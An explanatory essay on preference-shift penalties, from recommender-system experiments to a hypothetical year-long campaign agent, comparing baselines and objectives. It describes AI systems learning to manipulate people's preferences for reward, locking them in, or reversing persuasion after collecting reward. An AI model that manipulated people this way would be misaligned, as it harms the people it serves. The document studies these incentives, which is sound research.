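# Whether penalties on changing people's preferences can scale to open-ended autonomous agents

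## What a preference-shift penalty is, and what changes when the system is an agent

A preference-shift penalty is a term in an AI system's training objective that lowers the system's score when it moves people's preferences away from a chosen baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed such a penalty for recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a user sees next. Their worry applies to any system that earns its score by satisfying people. Such a system can raise its score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

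Developers now also build AI agents, which carry out whole projects with general tools and deal with many people along the way. Whether a penalty designed for a video feed can work for an agent depends on what information the penalty requires.

### Why a system gains by changing people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. At each step, a system either shows a user, Bob, conspiracy content or does nothing. Bob dislikes such content, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some. This also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing earns 100 points because the score now reflects his new preferences. The system's total is zero after two showings and positive after the third, so the best plan for any run longer than two steps is to convert Bob and keep him converted,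 although the original Bob would have wanted the system never to start.

Bob's reactions are part of the environment in which the system earns its score, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest, so the system can learn to manipulate him without anyone programming it to. The same can happen with content other than conspiracy theories, because serving some preferences earns a higher score than serving others. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a platform may hold more material for one taste than for another, and that a user with a strong taste for one kind of content may click more than a user with mild tastes.

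### The terms

A reward is the number the system receives for an action during training. A policy is the rule that takes everything the system has observed so far and returns its next action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

How far ahead that total reaches is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when an action is trained or chosen. With a horizon of two steps, converting Bob brings no gain over leaving him alone, and with a horizon of three it does. (Training that credits each action only with its immediate reward goes by the name of myopic training.)

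A preference is whatever in a person determines how they rank outcomes. The two papers define it differently. In the 2022 paper, a preference is a list of weights, one for each feature of the content, and an item's value to the user is the weighted sum of its features. The 2024 paper uses a broader notion, the "cognitive state" θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score −100 under one θ and +100 under another, as it does for Bob. The broader notion suits an agent better because an agent can change a person's choice by changing what they believe, without changing what they care about.

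A dynamics model predicts how people's preferences change in response to what the system does. Given the current state of the world, the current θ and an action, it returns probabilities for the next state of the world and the next θ. Designers have to learn this model from records of how people behaved, or assume one.

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system, which is why the penalty needs a baseline: the course of preferences against which a designer measures influence. To claim that a system influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper, one must first answer the question "relative to what?" Their own answer is a policy that always does nothing. Write π for the policy under study and π₀ for the do-nothing policy. Then π influences a person if

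P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

that is, if the probabilities of the possible courses of that person's preferences differ between the two policies. The difference between the two sides is the induced shift. Both sides describe whole courses over time, so a person who ends up with their old preferences after a detour still counts as influenced.

An influence incentive is a stricter notion, which exists when every policy that is optimal under the objective changes people's preferences relative to the baseline. If even one optimal policy leaves preferences on their baseline course, there is no influence incentive in this sense, though training may still produce a policy that influences people.

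A channel is any route by which an action affects a person's preferences, such as a message, a news story, a rule or another person. The simplest models of a recommender have one channel, the list of items on the screen.

With these terms the penalty takes a short general form:

training score = expected total reward − λ × (size of the induced shift).

λ is a weight the designer picks. At zero, the penalty disappears. The larger λ is, the more reward a policy needs to offset a given shift.

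### The task, in order

Carroll and colleagues argued in 2022 that before deploying a recommender, designers should estimate the preference shifts it would induce, evaluate whether those shifts are undesirable, and perhaps train the system to avoid them. Dividing this work into more steps helps anyone who has to build or judge such a penalty.

1. Choose a baseline. The designer decides which course of preferences counts as the uninfluenced one, and which departures from it the penalty should cover.
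2. Estimate the shift. The designer runs the dynamics model once under the candidate policy and once under the baseline, and compares the two courses. This happens before release, so the result is a forecast of how people would respond to a system they have not yet met.
3. Set a limit. The designer decides how much shift is tolerable, either through the weight λ, which lets reward buy some shift, or through a ceiling that no policy may cross whatever it earns.
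4. Train against it. The penalty or the ceiling enters the objective, and training compares policies on reward and shift together.
5. Test the result. Someone checks whether the finished system really leaves people near the baseline, preferably with evidence other than the estimate that guided the training.

The baseline has to be set before the induced shift can be estimated, because the shift is a difference from that baseline. The limit comes after the estimate because it has to be in the same units.

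### What differs between a recommender and an agent

An open-ended agent is an AI system that uses general tools to pursue a goal over many steps, and nobody lists its actions or contacts in advance. It differs from a recommender in several ways that affect the five steps.

The most obvious difference is that an agent can take many more kinds of action. A recommender picks items from a catalogue, and a designer can simplify even that choice, as in the 2022 experiment, which allowed its recommender six types of list. An agent with a browser, an email account and a budget can write to a stranger, order a survey, file a complaint or hire someone, and it can pass work on to other software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), which came out of a workshop of thirty experts, describes agents that plan, delegate, execute and revise their actions over time, using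 tools and sub-agents that different parties may run. One instruction from a user can set off a long chain of dependent sub-actions, and each added step makes it harder to trace a result back to its cause. A human supervisor may see only the final output, even when the step that mattered was an earlier tool call or a task handed to another service.

The number of people involved also changes when the system is an agent. A recommender keeps a separate history for each user of what it showed and what they chose, so its designer can model one person at a time. An agent affects people who never signed up for it and whom it may have no records of. Those people also talk to one another, so a change in one person's view can change another's.

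An agent's actions can also affect institutions. A newspaper, school board or regulator has no θ of its own, but it shapes the information and rules under which thousands of people form their preferences. If an agent's action leads an institution to change a rule, the change also affects people who have had no contact with the agent.

Recommenders and agents also differ in how long a task runs and when the reward arrives. The simulated histories in the 2022 experiment were ten steps long, and each step produced a choice the system could record at once. An agent's project may run for months and have a single result at the end.

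The last difference is that an agent's client may want it to change people's preferences. A recommender's designer can treat changes in taste as a side effect of pursuing engagement. But Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, and the same goes for an agent hired to raise funds, promote vaccination or run a campaign. The designer of such a system has to separate the influence that the client may properly ask for from the influence that the penalty should discourage.

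### How long the tasks now are

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and it differs from the optimisation horizon defined above.

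METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

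Figures from ordinary work inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of its agents in October at 46% on research tasks of two to four human hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that for an 80% success rate, tasks can be only about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's original tasks were self-contained, and a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. A public campaign is more like the messier work behind the companies' figures.

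None of this rules out a project that lasts a year. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they split into independent pieces, and much of a long project splits this way too. An agent could answer letters from the public every day for a year without doing any task longer than an hour, and its replies could still have a large combined effect on the people who read them. Long-range competence matters for the parts that don't split, where the right decision in the ninth month depends on what happened in the third.

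### The bus line

In a hypothetical case that combines these differences, a charity gives an agent twelve months to win a town vote on a new bus line. The town has 20,000 voters, a council, a local paper, and AI agents that work for other people.

The agent's reward is 1 if the line wins the vote and 0 if it loses. Its optimisation horizon covers the whole twelve months, since no reward arrives earlier. The relevant preferences are how much each voter wants the line compared with other uses of the town's money. The baseline is a course those preferences would have taken without the agent's influence. Voters change their minds about buses for other reasons too, such as when petrol prices rise, a factory closes or a neighbouring town opens a tram.

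An agent can influence people's preferences through many channels. Suppose the agent sends the newspaper some figures on how residents get to the hospital, and the newspaper prints a story. A resident's own AI agent condenses the story into two lines for a morning summary, and the resident mentions it to a colleague. The colleague's view of the bus line has now changed, though the agent took only the first of the steps that led to the change. The agent could also influence residents through the council. If it persuades the council to run a free trial bus for a month, people who have never read about the line may find that they like having it.

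The voters can also change in different ways. One learns that the line will stop at the hospital and votes yes, though what she cares about hasn't changed. Another comes to want a town with fewer cars, which had never mattered to him. Both have changed under the wide notion of a cognitive state, and each counts as one vote on polling day.

As with Bob, the agent can change the people who decide its reward. It can win by getting the council to draw a route that more voters already want, or by getting more voters to want the proposed route, and its reward is 1 either way.

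## How the penalty works in a recommender system

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* introduced the method in September 2021. It proposed keeping recommenders capable and training them to avoid unwanted shifts in users' preferences. Some researchers had instead suggested keeping recommenders short-sighted, so that they would gain nothing from changing their users. Carroll and colleagues published the full version of the paper in 2022.

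### From picks to preferences

In the formulas, the vector u_t holds a user's preference weights at step t, and a vector x of the same length holds an item's features. In a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues used the example of news that runs from dry journalism to sensationalised stories, with users' tastes spread along the same range. The value of an item to the user, which the paper calls engagement, is the product of the two vectors:

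engagement at step t = u_t · x_t,

where the dot stands for the weighted sum of the item's features.

The recommender never observes u_t. It shows a slate, which is a list of items, and records the one the user picks. To work back from picks to preferences, the designer has to assume a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each pick for any given preferences. The experiment used a standard one from economics:

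P(pick x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u_t · x).

The number β sets how consistently people follow their preferences. When β is zero, they pick at random from the slate, and when it is high, they nearly always pick the item they value most.

Carroll and colleagues say that inferring preferences looks too hard without this assumption or a similar one. Some algorithms learn the choice rule and the dynamics together, but they require the hidden state to change linearly and to have a known number of dimensions, and Carroll and colleagues didn't expect either condition to hold for real people. Their method still assumes less than earlier methods did. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides the field into work that takes an existing model of how people change from psychology or the study of opinion, and work that learns a model from data. It places the 2022 method in the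 second group.

### Simulating users under a new recommender

The dynamics model is a neural network that takes a user's past slates and picks as input and outputs a probability for each preference the user might have at the next step. Nobody can label the training data with true preferences, so the network is trained on recorded picks instead. The choice model uses the network's output and the next slate to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network to make those predictions match the recorded picks.

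A designer can then simulate a recommender that no user has met:

1. The network reads a user's real history and predicts the next preferences.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The choice model and the predicted preferences give a probability for each pick, and the simulation draws one at random.
4. The simulation adds the slate and the pick to the history and starts again from the first step.

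Averaging many such runs gives the expected course of the user's preferences under the new recommender.

This forward simulation starts from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced. If an old system pushed a user to an extreme, that user will look stable under a new system that keeps them there. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two further networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and the other predicts how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the start. The penalty depends on the second prediction because it compares the user's preferences with those they would have had under the other recommender.

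### The distance and the objective

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" in users' preferences and penalise departures from them, rather than trying to define harmful shifts. They accept that the list is incomplete and that the penalty will also apply to some harmless changes. They use two safe shifts. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀. In the other, the user's preferences develop as they would under a recommender that shows content at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

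The distance between the user's actual course and a safe one is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ],

where x_t is the item the user picks under the recommender being trained. It compares how much the user values the items they picked with how much they would have valued the same items had their preferences followed the safe course.

The experiment treats preferences and items as directions on a circle and engagement as the cosine of the angle between them. In an idealised case with numbers from the experiment, a user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° under random content. A recommender instead moves the user to 270° and shows items at 270°, so engagement is 1, the maximum. The same items are worth −0.77 under the initial preferences and −0.98 under those that random content would have produced, so the two distances are 1.77 and 1.98.

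The full objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Since each distance itself contains engagement, the terms combine into

With the penalty, the recommender's objective is (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × (value of the same items under u₀) + ν₂ × (value of the same items under random-content preferences).

The experiment gave the three terms equal weight, which amounts to a penalty weight of one third on each distance. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in front of the distance. Anyone implementing the method should subtract it, as the formula in the same appendix does.)

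Written this way, the objective does not directly measure how far the user's preferences have moved. The two added terms reward items that would have suited the user on a safe course, and the user's actual preferences affect those terms only through what the user picks. D can be negative when the items suit the safe preferences better than the real ones. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues classed the 2022 method among objectives that evaluate outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system. They acknowledged that such objectives can still give a system reasons to influence people, even away from the course their preferences would otherwise have taken.

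### The experiment

The experiment used simulated users because researchers can't look up real users' preferences. At each step, the simulated users' preferences shifted towards ones they expected future slates to satisfy. They expected those slates to look like the current one, but with its most common items even more common. A recommender that kept showing one kind of content therefore shifted users' preferences towards it.

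The simulation also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences. Users' consistency β had two peaks, 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them. Users started around 130°, and under random content most drifted to the lower peak.

The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training the networks and 2,500 for checking them. In half of the trajectories, an earlier recommender showed randomly chosen slates, each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, much as the random recommender would. The new recommenders could choose among six slate distributions, centred on six directions around the circle. Carroll and colleagues trained some myopically and others by reinforcement learning (RL) with a long horizon,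 in which a reward one step later counted 99% as much as an immediate one.

In the first round of tests the researchers used the exact dynamics of the simulated users in place of the learned networks. The results were averages over 1,000 trajectories:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items under initial preferences | Same items under random-content preferences | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
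| Unpenalised, myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Unpenalised, RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised, RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised RL got the most engagement by moving users away from their initial preferences and gathering them in one region. The myopic recommender had the same effect, but weaker. With the penalty, RL left users closer to both safe courses. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement would be unlikely to consider slight.

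The summed score is also the objective on which the penalised recommenders trained. A score of 16.05 therefore shows that RL can optimise this objective in this small world, but not that the objective captures what is good for users. The separate columns show that penalised RL served users' initial preferences better than the preferences they actually had. The items were worth 6.21 by the initial preferences and only 5.28 by the actual ones.

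### What happens when the model has to be learned

A real designer has no exact dynamics to consult. In the second round Carroll and colleagues trained RL recommenders entirely on users simulated by the learned networks. They then scored each recommender twice, once with the learned networks and once with the exact dynamics. (The published sums differ from their parts by a few hundredths.)

| Recommender trained in the learned model | Scored by | Engagement | Initial preferences | Random-content preferences | Summed score |
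|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Unpenalised | exact dynamics | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |
| Penalised | exact dynamics | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The learned model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. However, it slightly underestimated the penalised recommender's score and estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at more than twice its true value, an error ten times as large. A designer could not have corrected both estimates by subtracting the same constant.

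Nearly all of the large error is in one column, the value of the recommended items under random-content preferences. The learned model put this at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83, though it predicted the unpenalised recommender's engagement closely, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. The recommender had moved users 8.2 points from the random-content course, as measured by D, but the model's estimate was 5.0. The model was therefore wrong mainly about what users would have been like without the recommender. The appendix reports a similar weakness, in that the network that predicts this alternative course did somewhat worse than the others. Such errors are hard to detect, because a designer can check predicted picks against real ones but has no record of the course a user never took. The error arose even though much of the training data came from a policy close to the random one.

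Whether the learned model ranks recommenders correctly also depends on how far apart their true scores are. For the RL recommenders trained with exact dynamics, the paper reports estimates of 8.91 without the penalty and 14.87 with it, which clearly separate the two. But the model gave the penalised recommender trained in simulation a higher estimate (15.15) than the penalised one trained with exact dynamics, although the simulation-trained one had the lower true score (15.52 compared with 16.05).

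Four recommenders in one simulated world are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result affects how a designer can use such a model. A designer choosing between two very different candidates only needs the model to rank them correctly, but setting a limit requires accurate scores. With a pass mark of 5 on the summed score, for example, the unpenalised recommender would have passed on its estimated score of 7.17 but failed on its true score of 3.36.

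### What the method takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated world so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that real settings may lack that property. The simulated users had beliefs only about future slates, but the researchers expect real people to change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world. Learning such dynamics might take far more, and more varied, data. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, so the researchers suggest adding a "nothing" option.

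They did test one assumption, the choice model, by giving the method a wrong curve for β. Its predictions stayed close to those of exact inference, though larger errors in the curve made them worse. The error in predicted picks, which a designer can observe with real users, also indicated how wrong the choice model was. These results suggest the method can tolerate moderate errors in the curve, but real users may depart from the assumed choice model in other ways. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared simulated film choices with what users watched of their own accord. They concluded that a single choice model for everyone is too crude and simulations need models specific to the user.

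The vector u_t also captures only part of what people mean by preferences. Carroll and colleagues concede that it describes what drives behaviour at the moment and is poorly suited to long-term preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can conflict. Someone who clicks on sensational news every evening may wish they didn't, but a model trained on clicks doesn't capture that wish. Asking people directly also has problems. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that answers vary with whether people have to choose, rate or price the options, and that being asked helps to form the preference.

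### Later work on recommenders

Later studies support parts of the method without testing the whole. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) examines a penalty on harm rather than on preference shift, and shows why such a penalty needs a model of how preferences change. The recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its slate may find some elsewhere. Its objective is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm. If preferences never change, the penalty has no effect on what the recommender does. Showing the items the user likes most is optimal for every λ, because each click keeps the user from looking elsewhere. Once preferences move towards whatever the user picks, that policy can be far from optimal. In a test that started from real film ratings, recommenders trained to account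 for these changes did up to 77% better than the alternatives.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark for measuring manipulation. Simulated users first score every item one at a time, before any recommender has influenced them, and the benchmark later compares their picks and preferences with those scores. Across four simulated settings, two with hand-written rules and two based on data, algorithms that earned more clicks also tended to manipulate more. Algorithms also manipulated more when the system that had collected their training data was more manipulative. The 2022 method may have the same problem, since it also learns from the records of earlier recommenders. Zhu and colleagues argue that recommenders should be optimised under a limit on manipulation.

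Language models can also simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed fifty such users only action and horror films. They began rating those genres higher, particularly after more than twenty pages of recommendations. The experiment reproduced a known human tendency to like what is familiar, but *SimUSER* calls for further validation on other data. Reproducing this tendency is also much easier than predicting how much a given person's preferences will change.

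Nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on real users. One obstacle is access to data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), which studied whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for people to change their preferences, had to rely on a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) found that real people's preferences did change as they were recommended comics, and that heavy readers' preferences changed differently from light readers'.

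The closest evidence from a large platform comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

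This experiment measured an induced shift directly, using the chronological feed as the baseline and no dynamics model. It shows that the concern behind the two extra networks is realistic, although it did not test a penalty. A designer who estimated the algorithm's influence by switching it off for current users would have found almost none, because the shift had already happened and did not reverse.

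An early forum proposal would extend the method from recommenders to any AI system that learns its goals from human feedback. A cooking assistant, for instance, could learn to talk its owner into ordering toast to avoid baking a cake. One useful addition in the proposal is to let a person judge the simulated user's new preferences without seeing the material that produced them. The proposal also notes that data on how people change may be scarce for many tasks, and that for many of them nobody knows what a good baseline policy would be.

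## Choosing a baseline and deciding which changes to penalise

The 2022 experiment used a recommender that showed random content as its baseline, to approximate having no recommender. An agent with a browser, a budget and a goal has no such obvious baseline. Carroll and colleagues compared several options in 2024. Researchers who study side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room, had found before then that a badly chosen baseline can make a system do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

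### A model in which the reward function changes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that never changes. The 2024 paper replaces the single function with a family of them. Its model, the dynamic reward MDP, has five parts:

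- S, the states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the cognitive states θ that the person can reach
- A, the system's actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the dynamics model, with s′ and θ′ for the next step
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the points that the person gives to that step when in cognitive state θ

Any θ can score any step, including steps the person would live through with a different θ. The original Bob can therefore score a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist. If no policy is best according to every θ the person can reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content and the converted Bob always does.

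The designer resolves the ambiguity by choosing an objective, a rule that assigns a single score to each complete history of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice turns the model back into an ordinary MDP, provided that the state includes the history so far. The hard part is deciding whose judgement the score should follow. Recording θ as one more feature of the world doesn't settle this, because the designer still has to choose which θ scores each step. Better data wouldn't settle it either, because the difficulties arise even when the designer knows T and every R_θ exactly, as the paper assumes.

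The paper counts any departure from what would happen if the system did nothing as influence, whether or not the system gains from it. If a system is rewarded only for behaving unpredictably, and this happens to change people's preferences, the system has an influence incentive under this definition, even though the change itself doesn't increase its reward. This broad definition suits a penalty because accidental changes can do as much harm as planned ones. But it counts both lying and teaching as influence, so a designer needs another way to decide which influence to discourage.

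### What side-effect penalties do under different baselines

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties with the same general form as a preference-shift penalty. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. They trained agents in small grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives, and compared three baselines, each of which has a counterpart for preferences.

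The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Agents without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone. Agents penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt under two of the three distance measures, because this baseline also penalises changes that someone else causes, such as the person eating the sushi.

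For people, the starting-state baseline is their initial preferences. Suppose petrol prices rise and residents of the bus-line town begin to want better public transport. Under this baseline, the agent loses points for a change it did not cause, and it can regain them by talking residents out of their new view. This is lock-in, where the agent holds people to their earlier preferences even though they had good reasons to change.

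A designer can avoid that by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Changes with other causes then appear in both cases and cancel out. But Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem, which they call offsetting. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent loses points at every later step. Under most of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

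An agent that changes people's preferences could do the same. If the bus-line agent earns its reward on polling day and the penalty continues afterwards, the agent has a reason to turn voters against the line once they have voted for it, because that would return their preferences to the course they would have followed without the agent.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing instead, taking everything the agent did earlier as given. The agent is penalised for each change only once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. To catch delayed effects, the designer simulates the world forwards from both outcomes with the agent idle and compares the results. With suitable distance measures, this baseline avoided all the bad behaviour in the tests, though the researchers computed it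 with a perfect model of each grid world.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fails when a task requires the agent to set something in motion. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, doing nothing would lead to the collision, so driving on adds no penalty, and braking would probably count as a new change. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related case, a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

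Campaigns often start processes that continue without further action. Suppose the bus-line agent gives the local paper a figure and later finds that it is wrong. The agent was penalised for the expected effect on readers when it sent the figure. The spread of the error is now part of the default, so staying silent incurs no penalty, while a correction that changed thousands of minds would be penalised as new influence.

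The forum post recommends going back to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and changing the reward instead. If the agent earns points for as long as the vase is safe, it has a reason to leave the vase where it is. The post also points out that people sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it behind itself.

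This remedy transfers poorly to voters. Their support is more like the door than the vase, because the agent needs it to win the vote but the bus can keep running without it. Even if the agent were rewarded for every month of bus service, it would still have a reason to reverse its persuasion after the vote. Unlike closing a door, which restores the earlier situation, reversing the persuasion would influence the voters a second time.

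In the discussion under the post, its author explains that the baseline describes what happens by default, whether or not it should happen. The baseline is used to filter out changes that the agent didn't cause. If a person is heading for addiction by default, or a town for a decision based on false rumours, the agent would be penalised for helping either of them.

### Penalising only what people cannot undo

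The distance measure matters as well as the baseline. One measure in the 2018 experiments depends only on how easily the agent could still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In a town of 20,000 voters, an agent that had permanently changed one voter's preferences could change those of the other 19,999 with no further penalty.

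Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0),

where R(x; s) is how easily the agent can reach state s from x. This distance grows with the damage. One version of it ignores anything the agent could reverse, however long that would take. That version also stops the agent from putting the vase back, because taking the vase off the belt cost nothing in the first place.

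A similar penalty on preferences would have the appeal of leaving people free to change as long as they could change back, but it would not protect Bob. In the 2024 example, one step without conspiracy content returns him to his original views, so his conversion is reversible and the penalty would be zero for as long as the system kept him converted.

### Bob under six objectives

Instead of penalising distance, a designer can choose whose preferences to use when scoring the outcome. In Bob's case, the original Bob gives −100 points for each showing and 10 for each step without one, while the converted Bob gives 100 for each showing and −100 for each step without one.

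The table gives the totals for a run of ten steps that starts with the original Bob.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Leave Bob alone | Show content at every step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 100 | 800 | Convert him |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Convert him |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
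| Natural-shift reward | Those Bob would have had at that step without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Constrained reward | Bob's at that step, but the policy must keep his preferences on the do-nothing course | 100 | Not allowed | Leave him alone |
| Unanimity rule | The original Bob's and the converted Bob's, counted separately | 100 and −1,000 | −1,000 and 1,000 | Leave him alone |

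Real-time reward and final reward both favour the conversion, and final reward does so even over a single step, by 100 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which raters judge a reply after reading all of it. The bus-line agent's reward is closest to final reward, because it depends only on what voters want on polling day.

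A system that maximises real-time reward can act against a preference that every version of a person shares. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to an influencing action. Once changed, the same person gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but the system still influences the person at every step except the last, because the changed person scores both options higher.

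Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out unconverted. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the designer recorded his preferences, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then happened to return to his earlier views, the system would convert him again. Updating this record periodically might not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will still ask for conspiracy content. The paper similarly warns that a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's values at the outset may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would soon have begun to question.

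Natural-shift reward allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, but whether it avoids lock-in depends on when its do-nothing baseline begins. Suppose the system makes a new plan at every step and restarts the baseline from Bob's present state. If Bob is already converted, the system scores its next action by his converted preferences, which give 100 points to another showing and −100 to doing nothing. It shows him one more item, he stays converted, and the same calculation repeats, so the system never takes the single idle step that would restore his original views. An agent on a year-long project revises its plans constantly, so its designer would have to fix the start of the baseline in advance.

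Constrained reward does prevent influence, but in most of the paper's examples inaction is the only policy it allows. The unanimity rule, which the paper calls unambiguous desirability, permits influence when every version of the person is at least as well off by its own lights as under inaction:

expected score of π by R_θ ≥ expected score of π₀ by R_θ, for every θ the person can reach.

Among the policies that pass, the paper picks one where switching to any other passing policy could not benefit one version of the person without making another version worse off. This rule can permit real help, as in another of the paper's examples, where Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so an AI adviser may push Taylor towards either career. For Bob the rule permits only inaction, because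 the original Bob objects to every showing.

### The poet

Even initial reward can give the system a reason to change someone, although later preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and give −10 points to every further step of it.

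Initial reward scores every step by the ambitious Derek's preferences, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The outcome he ranks highest would change his preferences, so the system has to change them to reach it. Natural-shift reward leads to the same policy because Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so every step is scored by those same preferences. The paper adds that one can construct cases in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy.

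Real-time reward, which gave such a bad result for Bob, would not lead the system to push Derek into poetry, and neither would constrained reward or the unanimity rule. Carroll and colleagues judge that pushing him into it is the wrong result, but they acknowledge that this is a value judgement and that readers may disagree. Derek did say that he wanted to write even if it meant giving up happiness, and some people would thank a friend who held them to such an ambition.

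### The same numbers with a different story

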